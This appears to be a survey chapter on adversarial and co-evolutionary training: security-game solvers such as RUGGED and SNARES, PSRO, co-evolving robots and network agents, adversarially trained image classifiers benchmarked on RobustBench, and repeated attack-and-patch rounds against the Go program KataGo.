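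Jain and colleagues' program, RUGGED, uses double oracle. A map of southern Mumbai with 252 junctions and four checkpoints has at least 10^12 routes and about 10^10 ways to place the checkpoints. RUGGED found an exact equilibrium for it in about nine and a half hours on a desktop computer. Most of that time went into searching for best responses, because finding one is NP-hard for either side. Stopping early can save time. On an artificial network of 50 junctions, the gap between the upper and lower limits on the game's value fell to within 1% of the largest possible target value after about 210 rounds, while the exact answer took 310.

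*Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) made this far faster while keeping the guarantee. Its program, SNARES, first runs a quick search for any response that improves on the listed ones. It runs the slow, exact search only when the quick one fails, and it stops only when the exact search also finds no improvement. In one set of tests, it needed the exact search in about 16% of rounds for the attacker and 2% for the defender. With this two-step search and a better choice of starting options, SNARES solved the nine-and-a-half-hour problem in 31 seconds.

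SNARES also solved the game for the entire city, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets, in 13 seconds to two hours, depending on the numbers of checkpoints and targets. A later paper, *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games*, warns that solvers for maps of this size can still take days or more when the inputs change.

Jain, Conitzer and Tambe also proved a bound for the case where the defender never runs its exact search but the attacker still does. The defender's schedule then does at least as well as one that plays optimally about 63% of the time and sets up no checkpoints the rest of the time. They could not prove a similar bound for the attacker's quick search, because the streets on a route have to connect.

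All these results come from computation on maps. According to the 2011 paper, RUGGED would need further work before the Mumbai police could use it.

### Patrols in the field

Some security agencies use schedules from game-theoretic software. The four components could be four airport terminals that share one dog team. If the team keeps to a predictable rota, an attacker can hit terminal A on a day when the dogs are elsewhere, for a loss of 6. If the team picks a terminal at random with equal odds, A is still the best target, and the expected loss is 4.5. If the team uses the equilibrium odds, the expected loss falls to 8/3 with the same dogs and handlers.

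ARMOR, the system at Los Angeles airport, works on this principle, though its attacker's gains need not equal the police's losses. Officials estimate what each outcome is worth, and the software computes how often to cover each place, then randomly draws a schedule. The US Coast Guard's version, PROTECT, schedules boat patrols. Earlier systems assumed an attacker who always picks the best target, while PROTECT assumes one who usually prefers better targets but sometimes makes mistakes. In 2012, Shieh and colleagues described its use in the port of Boston. They compared its schedules with ones drawn up by people, and a team of mock attackers assessed the patrols.

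These deployments show that agencies can put randomised schedules into practice, but they are much weaker evidence of how many attacks the schedules prevent. Attacks on any one airport or port are too rare for a before-and-after comparison, and an attacker who gives up after watching the patrols leaves no record. The early systems were also designed for an attacker who knows how often patrols cover each target, which few real attackers will know exactly.

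These systems also do not train an attacker. They avoid cycling by computing the equilibrium of a game that people wrote down, so their success depends on whether that game lists the right targets and values them sensibly.

### From lists of options to trained policies

An exact search can find the best route on a street map, but there are too many possible neural networks to find the best attacker this way. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the exact searches with training. In PSRO, each item on a side's list is a trained policy, a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation.

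A round of PSRO works like this:

1. Play every listed attacker against every listed defender, and put the average results in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game. This gives each policy a weight.
3. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn at random according to those weights, and train a new defender against the weighted attackers.
4. Add both to the lists and fill in their results.

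The weights determine which kind of loop this is. If all the weight goes to the newest opponent, the two sides take turns responding to each other, as in the cycle over A and B. Equal weights on all past opponents give a version of fictitious play. Equilibrium weights give double oracle with trained policies. Under these weights, an old attack keeps its weight as long as it still threatens the current defenders, while the weight of an ineffective attack, such as one on D, drops to zero.

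Filling the table takes more computation as it grows. With 20 policies on each side it has 400 entries, and adding one policy to each side requires 41 more. Each entry is an average over many games, so it has some error. The result is a mix of policies, so the designer has to keep the old defenders and choose among them at random when the system is in use, as with fictitious play.

PSRO has no reliable stopping test. If a newly trained attacker does no better than the old ones, there may be no better attack, or training may have failed to find one. Keeping more opponents doesn't help distinguish these cases. The equilibrium weights are computed only over the attacks on the list, so the overlooked C would remain open however many policies the designer trained against A and B.

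### How co-evolving populations go wrong

Researchers in evolutionary computing ran into similar problems with populations of programs and robots. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes the most common outcome as a cycle in which each side keeps rediscovering strategies it had abandoned. Suppose predators chase in a way that works against prey that run straight. The prey learn to swerve, so the predators learn to wait for the swerve. Running straight works against a predator that waits, so the prey go back to it, and the predators return to their original chase. At each step, the side that changes does better against its current opponent.

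O'Reilly and colleagues list several other failures. An attacker may over-specialise, beating some defenders and neglecting the rest. A population may lose the ability to beat an opponent that has disappeared, which they call forgetting. The two sides may also disengage, losing useful feedback because they are badly matched.

A side may learn little from a very weak opponent. In a small experiment, Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained an attacker that sends units down a grid towards a team of four defenders. When both sides learned, the attacker sent simultaneous threats down opposite sides of the board in 94% of games. When it trained against defenders who moved at random, it did so in only 14%. It won those games in 14 steps on average, so it had little reason to learn anything more elaborate. This is a toy game, and the percentages measure how often the attacker used the tactic,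 not how well either side would do against a new opponent.

The scores can mislead. An attack that succeeds half the time will still succeed half the time if both sides improve equally, or if neither improves. A rising score may mean only that the opponent got worse. In Hill's game, defenders trained against random attackers survived 216 steps on average, and those trained against a learning attacker survived 83. The two teams were scored against different attackers, so the longer survival doesn't show that the first team was better.

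Biologists call it the Red Queen effect when both sides keep adapting but neither gains ground. O'Reilly and colleagues see something like it in attacks that flood websites with traffic. The number and range of sizes of these attacks barely changed over the period they show, although the attackers' methods kept changing. They also report that Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, shrank when defenders repelled it and grew again after its tactics changed. These are field observations in which nobody controlled either side, so we can't tell from them which defensive changes worked.

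### Archives, and what to put in them

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to save old opponents. In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed a hall of fame, which stores the best individual of every generation and tests new ones against the whole collection. A strategy then gains little from exploiting the latest opponent if it loses to the earlier ones.

Simione and Nolfi argue that a hall of fame guarantees progress only against past opponents, while a designer also wants progress against future ones. They cite an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano (1998) in which predator and prey robots trained against a hall of fame got steadily better against the robots in it, but ended up less effective than robots evolved without one. Simione and Nolfi suggest that a growing number of old opponents can trap evolution early in a mediocre solution. The hall of fame may hold hundreds of opponents but only a few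 kinds, and the robots then adapt to those kinds.

Drawing new opponents at random avoids that problem, but random opponents never get stronger. Simione and Nolfi note that in Othello, training against random opponents produced much poorer players than training against an archive that admitted only opponents that could beat all those already in it.

Their own method holds some opponents back from training, as machine-learning researchers do with test data. They keep 80 simulated predators and 80 simulated prey. In each phase, the computer sorts one side's opponents into ten groups by which robots do well against them, and picks the strongest from each group. Ten robots evolve against these ten opponents for 100 generations. The computer then tests the evolved robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80. A robot that has improved against its ten training opponents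 but got worse against the other 70 is likely to drop out. Wins over strong opponents count for more, so a robot that can beat an opponent few others can beat is more likely to be kept.

Current scores can't show whether this works, so Simione and Nolfi measure progress with Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament, which pits robots from each generation against opponents from every generation. If a predator from generation 1,000 beats prey from generation 2,000 more often than a predator from generation 500 does, the predators' improvement carried over to opponents they had never met. In a pure cycle, old robots would do well again whenever the opponents returned to an old strategy. Simione and Nolfi report that their method produced this kind of long-term progress, which they say earlier experiments had not shown, and that choosing clearly different opponents sped it up.

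The tournament still contains only opponents from the same run. If the prey never discover a particular way of escaping, testing against them won't show that the predators can't handle it.

O'Reilly and colleagues mention two other ways to maintain diversity. One is to keep some individuals that aren't currently the best. The other is to place both populations on a grid where each individual meets only its neighbours, so different strategies can survive in different parts of the grid. Because distant individuals compete less with each other, one briefly successful attack is less likely to replace all the others.

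### Attackers and defenders on simulated networks

A simulated network lets researchers run attacks that they couldn't try on a live one. O'Reilly's group built its evolving attack and defence programs into a framework called RIVALS, which also picks out useful defences for a human designer. Members of the group later used CybORG, a simulator for training network attackers and defenders, in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

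The scenario has four linked networks. Five defending agents can monitor machines, set up decoys, remove intruders, restore machines and block traffic. The attacking team starts with one machine and tries to spread and disrupt services. The defenders lose points whenever ordinary users can't do their work, whoever caused the problem, so they can't win by shutting everything off.

Hemberg and colleagues compared evolving one team against a fixed opponent that followed hand-written rules with evolving both teams. Across four ways of representing and evolving the teams, one-sided training gave higher peak scores that lasted longer. When both teams evolved, their best scores were lower, their worst scores were higher, and the scores fluctuated. With one of the four methods, the teams showed signs of alternating in the lead.

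The co-evolved defenders could still be better despite their lower scores, because they faced an attacker that kept adapting. Against the fixed attacker, even the randomly generated first teams always included one with a perfect score, so the best defenders had nothing more to learn from it. This is the simplest form of disengagement. Finding out which defenders are better would require running both kinds against the same new attackers, and Hemberg and colleagues list the lack of such a test as a limitation.

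The runs were also small. Each population had ten members, and each set-up ran six times, often for only about 20 generations. Testing every attacker against every defender took 100 pairings per generation, and each simulated attack lasted 75 steps. The results show that co-evolution changes the course of training, but not that a defence trained this way would protect even another simulated network.

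### Programs that fight in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) includes an outside test. The study used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify programs for Core War, a 1984 programming game. These short programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer. Each warrior tries to crash the others and be the last one running, and it can overwrite any part of memory, including its opponents' code and its own.

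They first used fixed targets, evolving a new warrior for 1,000 steps to beat each of 294 human-written warriors. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. A designer who looked only at the combined result would have badly overestimated how well any one program performed.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the loop from 96 different starting warriors. In each round, they evolved a new warrior in battles that included earlier winners, then added it to the line. They varied how many earlier winners took part, from just the latest one to as many as ten. To look for cycles, they counted sets of three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Using the full history instead of only the latest winner reduced the number of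 these sets by 77%.

They also tested the warriors against 317 human-written ones that hadn't taken part in the training battles. Average performance on this outside test rose over the rounds for every history length. So the warriors improved in general, even in runs with many cycles. But those runs still had some memory, because every round's search started from all the earlier winners, including those no longer used in the battles.

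Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. Some slowing down within each run was inevitable because adding a tenth earlier winner to a battle changes it less than adding the second did.

Diversity also mattered within each round. The search grouped warriors by how much memory they used and how many parallel threads they started, and kept the best warrior in each group. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best warrior, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds. A mediocre warrior of an unusual type can be a step towards a strong one, but a search that keeps only the current leader discards it.

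In Core War, every program is both attacker and defender, and both sides play by the same rules. A network defender has services to keep running and often can't see what the attacker is doing, so these results may not carry over. In the outside test, even a warrior that Kumar and colleagues picked out for its performance lost to some of the human-written programs, though it beat or tied 84.5% of them.

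## What has adversarial training done for image classifiers?

The attacker used to train an image classifier is a short search that starts afresh on every image and every version of the network. It keeps nothing from earlier rounds, so it needs no archive of past opponents. Researchers have used this kind of training for about a decade on the same few public image collections, with the same limits on the attacker, which makes it the best-measured case of training a system and its attacker against each other.

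### Small changes, found by following the gradient

The attacker can usually inspect the whole network, and the threat model limits only how far each pixel may shift. A digital photograph stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs show ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the standard limit is 8 levels up or down, written as 8/255. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the limit is usually 4/255. Such changes are barely noticeable to people but ruin an ordinary network's accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes for comparison one undefended network, which labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly before an attack and 0% after.

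The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the network's loss, then moves every value by the full 8 levels in the harmful direction. This works well if the loss changes along a nearly straight line over that distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one:

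$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step moves a pixel value more than 8 levels from the original, the operation $\Pi$ moves it back to the 8-level limit. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each in training. Seven steps could move a value by up to 14 levels, so the attacker can change direction along the way and still reach the limit.

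PGD does not always find the worst allowed change. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that a few isolated, far more harmful changes could still exist.

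Their training step puts this search inside ordinary training:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each to a random point within the allowed range.
2. Run PGD on each image to find a change that comes close to the worst.
3. Calculate the loss on the changed images, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

Step 3 treats the attack as fixed, although a different attack might work better once the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this simplification for smooth losses, because the adjustment also reduces the worst-case loss if the attack is the worst possible one. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but in Mądry and colleagues' runs the loss on attacked training images fell consistently.

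### From 44% to 74%

In the original experiments, the CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker could shift each pixel's value by up to 0.3 of the full range. Accuracy was 93.2% under a single 40-step attack and 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts, so the measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack.

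AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, provides a standard set of attacks for testing networks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and one of these aims for particular wrong labels. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image. A network gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail.

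RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings and records any lower accuracy found with another attack. The table gives the lowest known accuracies as of April 2026.

| Collection and limit | Network | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
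| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best entry, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The 2018 result has held up well, losing less than two points from its original estimate after years of better attacks. The CIFAR-100 row, from RobustBench's separate ranking for a similar collection with a hundred classes, shows how much harder the problem becomes with more labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has the best CIFAR-10 entry. Neither ranking has an entry newer than 2024, so later work that isn't listed may have done better. All these figures come from attacks that people have tried, so unlike certified robustness, which rests on a proof, they can fall when someone finds a better attack.

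*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 30 defended networks on ImageNet, with average accuracy of 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack at 4/255. The type of network makes a large difference. In tests by *EasyRobust* (2025), VGG13, an old design, reached only 49.14% on unaltered images and 23.08% under attack. A small vision transformer, a newer design, beat a conventional network of similar size by 4.3 points under attack.

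### More images, larger networks, more computation

Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training. In a 2020 paper, WideResNet-70-16, a large network design with several entries on the leaderboard, classified 57.14% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly without extra training images and 65.87% with them. By 2023, another team had reached 70.69% with the same design by adding 50 million synthetic images from an image generator. The teams also changed other parts of the training, so the gain of nearly 14 points is not due to data alone.

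Network size matters because a network must correctly classify the whole neighbourhood of each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image the same label, although they could learn the task without an attacker. But a smaller network trained on more images can perform better than a larger one for the same amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the computation used for the 2023 record with a network of 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained it on more images, and scored 0.9 points higher.

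Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record-setting network on 300 million distinct synthetic images, about 6,000 times the size of the original training set, using over 10^21 arithmetic operations. To predict how more computation would affect accuracy under attack, they trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic data in varying amounts and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

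The limit may come partly from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network and struggled with many of them. In some, the original object was no longer recognisable, and in others the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid. Assuming people would correctly classify every attacked image that the network did, their average accuracy over the full test set would be about 90%, close to where the curves level off. Dropping the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result suggests that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255.

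### When the attacker takes only one step

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with a ten-step PGD attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Replacing PGD with one-step FGSM avoids most of the extra computation, but it can make adversarial training fail abruptly.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows such a run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the training images, accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed while accuracy against FGSM jumped. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls this catastrophic overfitting and reports that accuracy against PGD falls to 0% even on the training images, so the network has learned to defeat one method of attack rather than memorised those images.

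Suppose the loss on an image rises from 0.1 to 5 as the attacker moves 4 levels in the harmful direction, then drops back to 0.1 at 8 levels. FGSM jumps straight to 8 and records a loss of 0.1, so training does not correct the high loss at 4. An attacker moving 2 levels at a time reaches the peak in two steps. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes this kind of change in real networks, where the loss suddenly stops being close to linear and FGSM stops working.

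An early remedy was to run PGD on a few training images occasionally and stop training when accuracy dropped. *Fast is better than free* used a one-step attacker with a random starting point and careful settings, and its network reached 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as Mądry and colleagues' network. A random start no longer prevents the collapse at larger perturbation limits. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) added stronger random noise before the step, which matched or beat the best earlier remedy with a third of the computation.

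Later tests found limits to that fix as well. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compared one-step methods on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 12/255. Plain FGSM training gave 80.23% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under AutoAttack. The noise method gave 62.56% and 30.17%, and the paper's own method gave 71.12% and 32.13%. A designer who checked only unaltered images would have picked the plain FGSM network, the least robust of the three. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) ran tests on CIFAR-100. At the largest limit it tried, the noise method also fell to 0%, and ten-step PGD training reached 4.13%, which is still too low to be of much use.

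### When training goes on too long

Multi-step attackers avoid the sudden collapse, but networks trained against them still develop a slower problem called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The attacker still finds strong attacks, but always on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the network increasingly learns to resist attacks on those images in particular.

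Their remedy, keeping the version that did best on held-out images, made a surprisingly large difference. Their network scores 53.42% on the leaderboard, slightly more than the 53.08% of TRADES, a 2019 method with a specially designed loss, although the networks differ in size. Some of the apparent progress from new training methods may therefore have come from stopping training at a better time.

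Since then, synthetic images have provided a steady supply of new examples for adversarial training. In most of the runs that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their curves, the network trained on each image only once, which left little opportunity to memorise it. But they found that overfitting begins earlier when the synthetic images are poor, so a generator's flaws can limit the benefit of adding more images.

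### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A defence can also make the attacker's search fail without making the network harder to fool. Suppose the designer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is. But moving a value from 100 to 108 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112, which doubles the attacker's change. An attacker can still find such changes by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient and including it when checking whether the altered image fools the network.

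In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obstructed gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on obstructed gradients. Catastrophic overfitting produces a similar weakness without anyone designing it, because training rewards any change that lowers the attacker's score, whether or not it makes the network more robust.

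AutoAttack's mixture of methods was meant to catch such cases. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) summarises its first large test, in which 48 of 49 published defences had lower accuracy than their original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

A fixed set of attacks can also miss a network's weaknesses. Several entries on the RobustBench leaderboard add a component to an already trained network. For these entries, RobustBench lists the result of an attack that was either adapted to the component or transferred from the original network.

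| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under the better-suited attack. The first entry would hold the CIFAR-10 record if its AutoAttack figure were right, and Bunzel's 2026 comparison still lists it as the most robust model.

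RobustBench's maintainers chose a standard test because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and no one can standardise them. They try to keep the test reliable by restricting which kinds of defence may enter. Reliable testing remains a problem for new defences. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a classifier whose internal state can jump after a small change to the image, and warns that a naive test would give a false sense of security. Wang tests it by also attacking stand-in models with usable gradients, including the original classifier. This is a much better test than AutoAttack alone, though the defence's designer chose the stand-ins.

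### Other kinds of change

The limit of 8 levels per value is only one way to define a small change. Another common limit, called $\ell_2$, applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10 this limit is usually 0.5, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, which is over the limit. But changing a single value by 127 levels stays within the $\ell_2$ limit and exceeds the first one. Each limit allows some attacks that the other excludes, so robustness under one doesn't guarantee robustness under the other.

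Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against changes that differed from those used in training. Accuracy held up for smaller changes, but on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded the training limit. The MNIST network seemed to resist large $\ell_2$ changes, but in 2018 Schott and colleagues used attacks that didn't depend on gradients and found it highly vulnerable to $\ell_2$ changes. The network had learned to filter pixel values through thresholds, which works on digits that are nearly all black and white as long as no value moves far enough to cross a threshold. This filtering also blocks gradients, so tests with PGD had overestimated the network's robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks.

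Training against several kinds of change at once helps, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that it left networks less robust to each kind than training against that kind alone. MultiRobustBench, a broader test by Dai and colleagues, covered 16 defended models, nine attack types and 20 strengths. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that accuracy against the worst of these attacks was below random guessing. The test is severe because the worst attack is picked from 180 combinations of type and strength, but a real attacker can also choose among attacks.

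### The cost on unaltered images

Defended networks make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 of them with that of the same or a similar network design after ordinary training. The defended networks' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, or 14.0 on CIFAR-100 if only exact design matches count. Only two defended networks did better than their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Many of the defended networks had extra training data, so the comparison may understate the loss of accuracy.

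The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk over time. Between the 2018 and 2024 networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 6.5 points on unaltered images and by nearly 30 on attacked ones. Designers can also trade accuracy on one kind of image for accuracy on the other. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, classifies 95.19% of unaltered images correctly. That is 1.5 points more than the record network, but its accuracy under attack is 4 points lower.

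Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. Suppose it gets none right under attack, as is typical of undefended networks. If all mistakes count equally, the 2024 record network then does better overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. If a mistake caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

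## Why did nine rounds of attack and defence not secure a Go program?

In the board game Go, an attacker can be a trained player that builds on what it learned in earlier rounds, unlike the search used against image classifiers. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained such an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The defender was stronger than any human from the start, but after nine rounds it still lost to attackers that play Go badly.

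In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is removed. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group can decide a game.

The defender was a version of KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches ahead before it plays. Researchers measure this search in visits. Each visit follows one line of play and adds a position to those already examined. With only one visit per move, KataGo relies on its network alone. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its late-2023 network needed only 64 visits per move to play above human level.

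KataGo learned by self-play, training against copies of itself. Idealised self-play converges to an equilibrium, as fictitious play does, so one might expect years of it to have removed any serious weakness.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that expectation by training an attacker against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond in any position, but could not see the network's weights. To keep the two sides matched, Wang and colleagues trained the attacker first against old, weak versions of KataGo, then against newer ones, and finally against the newest version with increasing amounts of search.

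Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker lured KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found what they call the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and slowly fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers write that someone who had played only a few months might find the saving moves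 in one of these games. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

KataGo is far stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs beat the attacker easily, because it had learned how to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well.

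Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. Other players then used the same attack against several other leading programs. The trained attacker that had discovered it adapted to new opponents less well than people did. Against programs it hadn't trained on, its win rate fell to 6.1% for Leela Zero and 3.5% for ELF OpenGo.

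### KataGo's patches

In December 2022, KataGo began training on positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from these hand-made positions. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions of the attack.

This stopped the known attacker, which lost all 50 games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker by continuing its training against the patched networks. It recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, still using rings.

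Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. Each table entry is the attacker's win rate at a given amount of KataGo search.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the patches | Original cyclic attacker | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 47% at 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned again | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
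| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 91% at 512 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |

Between the last two networks, KataGo's developer added positions from both of the December attackers to the training data. The patch worked against those two. By May 2024 the cyclic attacker won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker won none of 200 at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker fine-tuned in 2023 for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). It learned to build a larger ring, and with this tactic it won more than half its games against the newest network at 65,536 visits.

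In the version published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the original attacker's win rate against this defence from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation used for the defence. They don't give a visit count for the 92%. The 8% fits the larger-ring attacker, whose fine-tuning took 1,448 GPU-days in total, compared with about 18,400 for KataGo's whole training run from the start of the patches to May 2024.

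That comparison understates the computing the attack needed relative to the defence, because almost all of KataGo's 18,400 GPU-days went into ordinary self-play. If computing time was divided in proportion to the number of games, the games that began from prepared positions took well under 100 GPU-days, far less than the attack. The patches therefore show what a very small amount of adversarial training can do, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that a much larger amount would make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical.

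### The gift

The gift attack relies on Go's superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position, and does not involve rings. The attacker arranges its stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones survives when it should have died.

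Tseng and colleagues found this attack by fine-tuning an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to use rings. Training the new attacker took, in total, 6% as much computation as training the network it beat. But the attack succeeds much less often once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. Pelrine could copy it against KataGo at one visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512.

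A KataGo developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's blog post about the experiments. The superko rule almost never changes which move is best, and similar shapes appear in real games where the gift does no harm. The network seems to have learned that the shape is safe in general, since its predictions in these positions stay the same under a different superko rule. The mistake shows up just two or three moves later, so a little more search corrects it. Search helps much less with a ring, which can be doomed many moves before its capture.

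### Nine alternating rounds

KataGo's patches responded to attacks that people had found and described. Tseng and colleagues automated the process and gave the attacks a much larger share of the training. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, and each round had two steps:

1. Fine-tune the defender. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it doesn't forget how to play ordinary Go. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
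2. Fine-tune the attacker against the new defender, starting with little defender search and increasing it. Stop when the attacker wins often enough at a high visit count, or when the budget for the round runs out.

In every round, the defender soon won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. Training the defender took 282 GPU-days across all nine rounds. Training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as many, and this limited how many rounds the team could run.

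Tseng and colleagues then played every attacker against every defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. With 4 visits, the defenders remained vulnerable throughout. The attackers also improved steadily, and each could generally beat the defenders from earlier rounds.

This loop did not cycle as the predators and prey did in the evolutionary experiments. The defender's training data still contained games from every earlier round, which probably kept it from forgetting old attacks. This was an unplanned effect of the large store of past games that Tseng and colleagues had copied from KataGo's training.

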